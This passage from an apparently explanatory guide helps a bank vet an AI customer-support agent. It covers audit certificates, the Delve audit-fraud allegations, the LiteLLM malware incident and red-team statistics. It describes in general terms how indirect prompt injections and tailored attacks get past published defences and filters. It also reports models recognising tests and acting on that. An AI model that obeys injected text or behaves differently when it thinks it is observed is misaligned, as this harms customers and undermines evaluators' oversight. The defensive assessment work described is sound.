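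The Cloud Security Alliance's many roles are a concern. It writes the AICM and the questionnaire, grades the answers, runs the registry and sells membership to the suppliers on it. A supplier with 26 to 75 employees pays the Alliance €2,100 for a Level 2 certificate, on top of the auditor's fees, and the largest suppliers pay €12,000. Corporate members get 20% off. The Alliance also contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, whose trustmark it now displays.

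Andesite's page describes a "Trusted Cloud Provider" trustmark. To earn it, a company has to be a corporate member of the Alliance, volunteer for it regularly, and employ at least one person who holds its cloud-security qualification. A buyer could easily mistake the trustmark for a finding about the product.

Some of the fees are less worrying than others. The price list has no charge for a plain self-assessment, the grading fee is the same whether a supplier passes or fails, and outside auditors do the Level 2 assessments. But a supplier pays the certificate fee only if it gets a certificate, which creates the incentive that Edelman criticised at TRUSTe. A source from the period counted two certificates that TRUSTe revoked in ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

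Edelman proposed that regulators make certifiers publish the complaints they receive. The Cloud Security Alliance could do something similar without a regulator by publishing how many entries it has rejected or removed, and why. Until it does, the bank can email the Alliance to ask for this information.

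## Read an auditor's certificate or report

The vendor's registry listing may lead the bank to documents that an outsider wrote. Suppose the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report, and its salesperson calls the product "fully audited". The two documents probably come from two firms that did different jobs, and it's possible that nobody at either firm ever sent the agent a message.

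### What the outsider examined

| Document | What the outsider examined | What the bank could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor's system for managing information security | Whether the vendor has a working process for finding and treating risks to customer data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's system for managing AI | Whether the vendor assesses the risks of its AI products in an organised way |
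| SOC 2 Type I report | The design of the vendor's listed controls on one date | Whether the rule for approving changes to the agent makes sense |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The design of those controls, and how they worked over a period | Whether staff followed the rule from January to June |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent, including technical tests | Whether the agent met the standard when testers attacked it |
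| HITRUST's AI certification | The security controls around a deployed AI system | Whether the vendor has put HITRUST's list of controls in place |

For the two ISO standards, the auditor checks that the vendor identifies its risks, decides what to do about them, makes people responsible for the work and reviews the results. The vendor makes many of these decisions itself, so in principle it could record prompt injection as a risk, decide that the refund limit makes the risk acceptable, and pass. The certificate gives a scope and dates but no findings, so the bank should ask for the audit report as well. For ISO/IEC 27001, it should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards the vendor has chosen and explains any it has left out.

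A SOC 2 report is much more detailed. It covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to the American accountants' institute AICPA, cited by TechInformed. The vendor lists the controls, often with an adviser's help, and the auditor tests them. The auditor also judges whether the list satisfies the AICPA's general criteria, but those were not written for refund agents. If the vendor did not list the check that ties each record lookup to the logged-in customer, the auditor may have no reason to test it.

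AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the bank's top question because of its quarterly red-teaming, though it isn't meant to cover general matters such as staffing. The bank needs the test report to learn which attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, and whether the agent they attacked could issue refunds, because the certificate alone doesn't include those details.

### HITRUST's case against governance certificates

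HITRUST, which sells security certification, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a company manages AI but not how it protects AI. Auditors of management systems usually sample the evidence, so they may never test some of the listed controls. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's system is far less secure. HITRUST adds that some certification bodies are accredited and others aren't, and that buyers can't easily tell a rigorous audit from a poor one.

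HITRUST's alternative has 44 AI-specific security controls, which HITRUST adjusts to how a company has deployed the AI. The company must implement every applicable control, an independent assessor must test each one, and HITRUST reviews the assessors' work centrally.

HITRUST profits if buyers accept this argument, but most of it is right. Researchers found a data-theft flaw in Microsoft's Copilot between clean ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which illustrates what the standard leaves open. HITRUST goes too far, though, in claiming that its own certificate proves AI systems secure. Testing a control usually means confirming that it is in place and does what it should. An assessor could confirm that the vendor's input filter is running and blocks a set of known attacks, and a customer could still get past it by rewording one of them. The bank should ask a HITRUST-certified vendor, like any other, whether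 anyone has tried to get another customer's records out of this agent and what happened.

HITRUST doesn't tell companies to drop ISO/IEC 42001. It thinks most need to understand the two certificates' separate roles, which is sensible.

### Reading a SOC 2 report in order

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, an anonymous exposé of a compliance company, describes the usual parts of a SOC 2 report:

| Part | Who writes it | What the bank can use it for |
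|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The auditor | The overall opinion, the period and the auditor's name |
| Management's assertion | The vendor | A signed promise that the vendor's statements are accurate |
| System description | The vendor | The scope, the companies left out and the customer's duties |
| Controls and tests | The vendor lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results | Exceptions, and controls that the auditor couldn't test |
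| Other information | The vendor | The vendor's explanation of anything that went wrong |

The bank should read the scope before the auditor's opinion, because a good opinion about the wrong product is useless. Suppose the vendor's report covers its "customer messaging platform" from 1 January to 30 June 2026, and the vendor added the refund function in August. The audit would not have covered that function, which is the part of the product that worries the bank most.

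The bank is reading the report in December, five months after the period ended. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests asking what has changed since then, including infrastructure, suppliers and the security team. The length of the period also matters, because if the vendor reviews staff access to customer records every quarter, a three-month report may cover only one review, while a twelve-month report should cover four.

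Next, the bank can check the auditor by looking up the firm's licence and asking who chose it, who paid it, and whether it also helped the vendor design the controls. AICPA rules require the firm to be independent in fact and in appearance. For an ISO certificate, the bank can search IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates.

An exception is a case where a control failed the auditor's test. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions, and the auditor picked 25 changes and found 24 approvals. The bank should ask what the 25th change did and why nobody approved it. As with the questionnaire, a sample with no exceptions isn't conclusive. If 11% of all changes had skipped approval, a sample of 25 would still miss them about 5% of the time.

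The bank also needs to check the report for controls that never ran. When a control depends on an event that didn't happen, such as a security incident, auditors commonly record no exceptions and note that they couldn't test whether the control worked. A vendor's plan for shutting down a hijacked agent may get this result, in which case the report gives the bank no evidence of how well the plan works.

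Exclusions are the suppliers and systems that the auditor didn't examine. The vendor's report might leave out the model company and the cloud provider, even though every customer's message passes through both. The bank should ask for those companies' own reports and read them in the same order.

Finally, the vendor usually lists duties that it assumes its customers carry out, such as giving the agent's account access only to the records it needs. The auditor's opinion assumes that the bank does this. If the bank gives the account access to the whole records database, a clean SOC 2 report offers very little protection against a leak. The bank should assign each duty on the list to a named member of staff before the agent goes live.

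### The allegations against Delve

Reading a report carefully is worthwhile only if an auditor did the work behind it. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits, and it advertised that it could get them through in days rather than months. In late December 2025, an unnamed sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, alleging that the company had left a spreadsheet public with links to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, told clients that somebody had made the document public by mistake, that it linked to draft reports, and that the fraud claims were false.

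In March 2026, DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those clients, published an analysis of the leaked files. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers, and 492 contained the same grammatical mistake. DeepDelver concluded that Delve had produced the reports from one template, to which each client added only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and verdict before the client had added anything.

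The 259 Type II reports among them had identical results for four controls. In each report, the auditor couldn't test three of the controls because there had been no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff's roles, and no departing customers whose data needed deleting. The fourth control was about insurance, but its result was about incidents.

If each company had a generous 99% chance of keeping all its customers during its three-month period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95% each, it would be about one in 600,000.

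A buyer with only one of these reports could hardly have noticed the pattern, because it is not unusual for a small company to lose no customers in three months. The pattern shows up only when somebody compares many reports, so a bank with hundreds of suppliers has good reason to keep their reports together and search them for repeated sentences.

DeepDelver also accuses Delve of supplying ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and of marking staff as trained when they had done no training.

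Delve denies all of this and says it neither fakes evidence nor signs audit reports. In its first reply, it said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients can choose their own auditor, and that templates are normal in this business. It later accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and cherry-picking screenshots. In April, Kaushik blamed an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data, but admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard" (Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*). The start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve by then.

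Delve's defence explains some of the evidence. Any compliance company reuses wording for policies and tests, and a draft may contain placeholder text. It is much harder to see why a draft would contain a test result before the auditor had a description of the company. But drafts can't show what the auditors did afterwards, and DeepDelver is anonymous.

DeepDelver also reports that Delve's software drafted answers to buyers' security questionnaires, and that some answers claimed a 200-hour penetration test that never took place. DeepDelver's employer knew the claim was false and kept quiet. Quite a few buyers never opened the SOC 2 report. Others asked for proof, and the employer lost several of those deals. The bank can learn a lot from a simple request, such as asking for the penetration test report.

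### Malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use more than 100 different models through one interface. The bank's vendor could easily be using it in the support agent. LiteLLM's makers advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. On 26 March 2026, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the certification work.

Two days earlier, attackers had published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers download libraries. The sequence was roughly this:

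1. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a free security scanner made by another company.
2. LiteLLM's build system, the set of programs that tests and publishes each new version, ran Trivy as a safety check. It hadn't "pinned" Trivy, which means fixing the exact version to use, so it ran a compromised one.
3. All the steps of the build shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new versions sat there permanently. The compromised scanner could read them.
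4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon after.

Steps 2 to 4 come from *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026). TechInformed attributes the account of step 1 to Trivy's maintainer. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from any computer that ran it and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. A security researcher told TechInformed that people noticed the malware because a bug in it caused a crash.

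The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official ready-made package, because neither relied on the malicious versions (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)). The total damage is uncertain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI wrote that summary, so the numbers need confirming.

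One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. It disclosed a breach on 31 March. An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data, including video interviews and identity documents.

### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation firm, to trace the attack, and paused new releases until it had rebuilt its release process. On 30 March it announced that it would seek SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification again, with a different compliance company and independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that the new report is ready and the recertification is complete, but doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27001, so a buyer who wants that certificate should ask for it.

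Delve offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, and promised a new network of auditors.

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) counts five proposed class actions against Mercor in the first week of April, though it could not confirm the name of the fifth case. Most of the suits are in Northern California, where HR Dive found at least four that month. The plaintiffs worked through Mercor and allege, among other things, that it failed to use multi-factor authentication and to encrypt sensitive data. Plaintiffs in a Texas case also sued Delve and LiteLLM's maker, alleging that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM displayed certificates obtained this way to users such as Mercor. Bloomberg Law describes a proposed class action by five plaintiffs against the same three companies, partly under an Illinois law on AI analysis of job interviews.

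As of April, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, all the claims were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable. The Texas case is the one for buyers to watch. Mercor wasn't a client of Delve, the compliance company, and the plaintiffs never bought anything from Delve or LiteLLM, but they are trying to hold Delve responsible to them.

### Two failures that look like one

Whether LiteLLM's certificates were fake is a separate question from whether that is why the malware got in, and the two questions need different answers.

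One question is whether a real audit took place. If DeepDelver is right, any client that paid Delve and clicked through the forms got a clean report, so the report had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The ratio could be below 1 if careless companies were most drawn to a fast, cheap audit, as Edelman found with website seals. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test, after Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. Nobody has shown that LiteLLM's reports were unsound. The Texas plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's break with Delve as an admission, but a company in a security crisis would have good reason to drop a supplier accused of this, even if its own audit had been sound.

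A sound audit probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. A good auditor might have questioned the permanent passwords or the shared build environment, if the build system was in scope and LiteLLM had listed a control for it. Fixing either could have stopped this attack or made it much harder. However, the auditor would have been looking at a past period in which Trivy was still safe. The usual check that engineers reviewed each software change wouldn't have caught the attack either. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main copy of its source code, because the attackers had published their versions directly to PyPI.

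To guard against the first failure, the bank can contact the audit firm, ask what it tested and request the evidence behind a few of its results. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests being suspicious of several certifications bundled for under $15,000 in under 60 days. The second failure calls for protections that don't depend on the auditor. The vendor should pin its library versions and check where each library came from, and the bank should limit what a thief could do with the agent's credentials.

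### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even a genuine auditor relies on some of what the company says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that reliance explicit. The levels are for audits of companies that build AI models no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | How long | What the auditors can see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
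|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through the interface that programmers use, plus a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
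| AAL-3, high | Several years | The models' full internals, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

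After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful, but it covers one system and soon goes out of date. At AAL-2, the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, compare its policies with what staff actually do, and check that the model they are examining is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at either level can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud.

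The top two levels are meant to catch a company that lies, but they require technology that isn't ready. Auditors would need to account for the company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, and they would need cryptographic proof that nobody had altered the records. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, hardware that can prove what it has been running, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers.

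Access is another obstacle, because a company won't hand over its most valuable secrets unless outsiders can inspect them without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one system for this, but only on small models that weren't in public use. Payment would also have to change, because Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of such models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

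Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But they are fairly frank that what is available now is weak, and note that an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries.

The bank's vendor isn't in this class, and an AAL-1 audit might cost more than the whole contract. The scale is still useful because the bank can ask the same three questions about any assessment: how long it took, what the assessors could see and what they took on trust. A SOC 2 Type II report covers months but usually relies on the vendor's own records, while a penetration test may last only a week but lets the testers see directly whether an attack works.

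The bank can also ask whether the model company has had an audit at one of these levels. A good result would be reassuring about the model, but Brundage and colleagues describe several ways such an audit can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier one. Somebody may change the product's instructions or tools after the audit. Most important for the bank, parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses to discuss other people's accounts in an ordinary chat may still reveal another customer's details when the vendor connects it to a records lookup that returns them.

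### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

Buyers who require certificates presumably believe that certified companies have fewer breaches. HITRUST's advertised 99.62% "breach-free rate" seems to prove this. It means that about one in 263 of the environments HITRUST has certified had a breach.

The number can't settle the question because there is no comparison group. A buyer would learn almost nothing from the certificate if similar uncertified environments had a breach rate of 0.4%, but a great deal if their rate were 4%. The 9.6% from Marsh McLennan's insurance study isn't a suitable comparison because it covers whole companies, while a certified environment may be a single system inside a large company. If criminals broke into the company's payroll, the certified system could still count as breach-free.

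Certified firms also differ from other firms before they are audited. Those that can afford certification probably have bigger security teams, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They may also hold more valuable data and attract more attackers, which would make it look less effective. A convincing study would match certified and uncertified firms by size, industry and the data they hold, count breaches the same way for both groups, and compare each certified firm's breaches before and after certification.

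Such a study would have to be large because breaches are rare. If certification halved the annual breach rate from 0.76% to 0.38%, researchers would need about 6,150 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A scheme with a few hundred members would be too small for this, even if its certificate worked very well.

Marsh McLennan's study of insured companies and Edelman's study of website seals reached different conclusions, and neither examined ISO certificates or SOC 2 reports. AI-specific certificates are newer than both of those.

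For now, the bank should be wary of any salesperson who quotes a breach rate without a comparison. It can instead ask the vendor what incidents it has had in the past three years, how it discovered each one, and how long it took to tell its customers. A vendor that reports two small incidents with dates and causes may be a better choice than one that reports none, since the second may have failed to notice its incidents.

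## Test the system and confirm that the tested version is running

An auditor can confirm that the vendor's staff follow every procedure without learning whether a customer can get someone else's records out of the agent. Testers have to attack the agent to find that out. The bank then has to check that its customers will be using the version that was tested, because vendors change these systems often.

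### Who attacks what

A penetration test covers ordinary software, such as the vendor's servers, login pages and databases, and produces a list of flaws rated by severity. For example, testers might find that the records service returns any file to someone who contacts it directly instead of through the agent.

A red-team report on an AI system covers what people can make the model do by giving it text. Testers send the agent messages, or plant text in documents that it will read, and count how often the attacks succeed. They have to count because a language model can respond differently to the same message, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try.

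A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model. The model company would write the card relevant to the bank. Developers run these tests on their own agents, so the card won't cover the vendor's instructions or the refund function.

### What a usable report contains

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick agents built on 13 models by planting text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, but the competition is still a good example of a test whose organisers explained what they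 did.

| Detail | In the competition | What the bank needs from its own testers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 13 named models | The agent's version number, the model's exact identifier and the test dates |
| Configuration | "Thinking", in which a model reasons before it acts, was off for all but three models | The instructions, tools, safeguards and settings that customers will get |
| Attacker's access | Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger | Whether testers had customer accounts, could plant letters and knew the defences |
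| Number of attempts | About 12,000 on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts at each goal, including the ones that testers abandoned |
| Definition of success | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid the fact | Money leaves or a record reaches the wrong person, whether or not anyone could notice |

The definition of success can change the result a lot. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts triggered the harmful action, but the success rate was only 8.5% when the attack also had to hide the action from the user. The bank would want the 16% figure, because it loses the £200 even if the agent reports the refund.

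Configuration can matter even more. Anthropic tested a browser agent, which reads and clicks through web pages, running on its model Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A vendor could quote the 0.5% in good faith while running the model without those safeguards.

A test can be harsher or gentler than real life, depending on the access it gives the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see the conversation they are trying to hijack. That seems a little too confident, because successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas and someone with more time might have done better. The competition also left out attackers who adjust their approach over several turns,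 as any customer chatting with the bank's agent could.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the study, and their companies' models were in the ranking. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism in the attacks unlikely.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent attempts to get another customer's record, and every one fails. If each attempt had a probability p of working, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)^300. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

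(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. If one of the 300 attempts had worked, the bound would be about 1.6%.

The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the bank believed before the test, as with the likelihood ratio, so this result doesn't mean that the probability is 95%.

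An attacker can keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
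| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, testers need about 300 failed test attacks for every try the attacker gets. Automated tools can send the 30,000 messages needed to cover 100 tries, but a team of people can't. The bank can instead limit the number of tries. If it suspends a customer's access after ten suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message has about a 10% chance of success, at least until they open another account.

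Whether a 1% success rate is tolerable depends on the harm. An attacker who tries for a £200 refund every minute of a 48-hour weekend, and succeeds 1% of the time, takes about £5,760. A daily ceiling on refunds would reduce that loss. The same attacker going after records would get about 29 of them, which the bank can't take back.

These calculations apply to the model. A few test refunds on either side of the limit are enough to check a refund ceiling in ordinary payment software. It helps if the red team reports, for each goal, how often the model tried to do the wrong thing and how often the outer safeguards allowed it.

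### Attempts that aren't independent

If the 300 attempts are rewordings of ten attacks, the testers have closer to ten independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, and one found 7,132 working attacks while the other found 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model to resist each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. Attacks succeeded in up to 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% for the other. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks had mostly reworded a few tricks. The comparison covered only 40 tasks, so the exact percentages are imprecise,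 but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A vendor that advertises "thousands of attacks" should be able to say how many different kinds there were.

An average success rate can also hide a weak spot. In the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and every scenario had been equally hard, about 30 scenarios would have been broken at least once. Only 13 were. The attempts weren't spread that evenly, but the most likely explanation is still that some scenarios were much easier than others. An attacker who finds an easy one succeeds far more often than the average rate.

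The bank should therefore ask for a separate rate for each goal. An overall rate of 1% could mean that records and refunds are both quite well protected, or that testers failed in all 270 attempts to get a refund but got a stranger's record in 3 of 30 attempts.

Testers should also repeat attacks that look promising. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A tester who tries each attack only once will miss some that work half the time.

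### Attackers who study the defence

All these bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried. The best evidence of how much that matters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules). The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

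One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks out the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Attacks from a standard list beat it as little as 1% of the time, but tailored attacks beat it more than 95% of the time. The AICM's guidelines for AIS-15 suggest similar markers, so the bank shouldn't treat using them as proof that it meets the requirement. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injections. The attack success rate against it rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with tailored ones.

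Separate filters, which screen text for signs of an attack, did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and tailored attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

Knowing the design also helped attackers. An automated attack on a defence called MELON worked 76% of the time without information about how MELON operates, and 95% of the time with it. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

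The bank should expect somebody to adapt to its defences eventually, even if not in the first week. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be beaten, not how much it would cost. A fraudster trying to steal £200 won't rent a cluster of computers for a day, so those results may not predict the attacks the bank will face. But the contest entrants succeeded with limited information and without a cluster, and once one person finds a working attack, others can copy it.

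The bank's testers should be skilled, know how the agent's defences work, and have time to revise attacks that fail. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the competition's other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Replaying a list of old attacks, most of them from weaker models, is therefore an easy test for a vendor to run.

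Even the best test, if no attack succeeds, can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. One successful attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but ten thousand failed attacks show only that it withstood those people, using those methods, for that long.

### The figures in system cards

By late 2026, the leading developers were publishing much better numbers than those in the competition, and the bank will probably see some of them in the vendor's sales material. The figures below all concern indirect prompt injection. They come from developers' own cards and from press accounts of them: Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

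| Model | Who built the test | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, for browser agents | None in 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.77% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0.21% per attempt |

OpenAI reports the last figure as a resistance rate of 99.79%. An attacker with 100 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at Sol's rate, but would have about a 19% chance at Astra's.

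The two figures for Sol show why a percentage must be reported with the number of attempts. Two products that report 3.77% and 20.0% could be running the same model. The tests also contain different attacks and scenarios, so only figures from the same test are comparable, even after allowing for the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 was about ten times as hard to beat as Sol.

The zero in the table means that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, so the bound applies. If those scenarios were a fair sample of what browser agents meet, an attacker of that strength could break less than about 2.3% of such situations. But they are probably not a random sample, since Anthropic chose them, and the bank's agent doesn't use a browser.

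If attempts were independent, Opus 5's single-attempt rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen tries. Gray Swan measured 2.0%. The gap is similar for the older Opus 4.8, with 7.2% calculated and 5.5% measured. This fits the competition, where some targets resisted repeated attacks and others failed repeatedly. Assuming independence may therefore overstate an attacker's chance against an average target and understate it against a weak one.

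Some developers describe their tests carefully. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them identifies which one each test used. It also discloses that Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. It has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, so readers have good reason to ignore a vendor's perfect score on either.

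Another problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. When Anthropic audited the general behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for the slightly older Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little idea of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Nobody has shown that it distorts prompt-injection scores, but the bank can easily reduce the risk by making its tests look like an ordinary working day, with plausible customers, routine complaint letters and realistic balances.

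A product can also be insecure even when its model scores well. Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to trick in the Gray Swan competition. VentureBeat reports that the security company PromptArmor still got private data out of an Anthropic product running on that model, because the product's restrictions left one approved route open. The bank should treat a good system card as a reason to shortlist a model, and still pay someone to attack the finished agent.

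### Checking that the tested version is the one in use

Suppose version 4.2 was tested thoroughly in November. In March, the bank needs to know whether its customers are using that version with the same underlying model. Engineers have four main tools for checking this, and each proves something narrower than its name suggests.

Model signing protects the file that contains the model's weights.

1. The model company runs each file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string.
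2. It lists the strings and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have.
3. It publishes the signed list with a matching public key.
4. Anyone who installs the model hashes the files again, compares the strings and checks the signature with the public key.

If everything matches, the files are the ones that the key's owner signed. But if someone had poisoned the training data beforehand, the company would have signed a model with a backdoor, and the check would still succeed. A thief with the key could also sign anything, much as the LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials to publish under the project's name. The bank's model is hosted, so the bank never has the files and has to ask whether the model company runs the check.

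The vendor's build software can write a new AI bill of materials for each version, with a version number and hash for each part. The bank can then compare March's list with November's to see what changed, or search the list for libraries with known flaws. The list includes only what the vendor declares, which for a hosted model may be just a name. The bank should also ask the vendor to add the agent's standing instructions and tool permissions, which matter as much to the agent's security as any library.

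Remote attestation lets a computer prove what software it has loaded. (It has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report.)

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into a chip in the server.
2. As the server starts, the chip hashes the software and stores the results where that software can't alter them.
3. The bank sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes. Because the number is new, the server can't send back an old answer.
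5. The bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the tested version.

This is the strongest of the four, since the bank relies on the chip maker rather than the vendor's word. It shows that a genuine chip on that machine has loaded that software, but not that the software is any good. It also doesn't cover instructions that the agent fetches after starting, unless the vendor has arranged for the chip to measure those too. The bank's connection has to be tied to the same chip, or the vendor could prove the state of one server and connect the bank to another. Few small vendors are likely to offer this yet, and Brundage and colleagues expect hardware proof only at the top level of their audit scale.

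Version pinning, which LiteLLM had neglected for its security scanner, has to cover every part of the agent. The vendor pins each library to a version number, and preferably a hash, and each hosted model to a dated version, because the model company can point a general name at a newer model. Pinning prevents accidental changes, but an outsider can't verify it without seeing the settings and logs. A pinned library also doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it.

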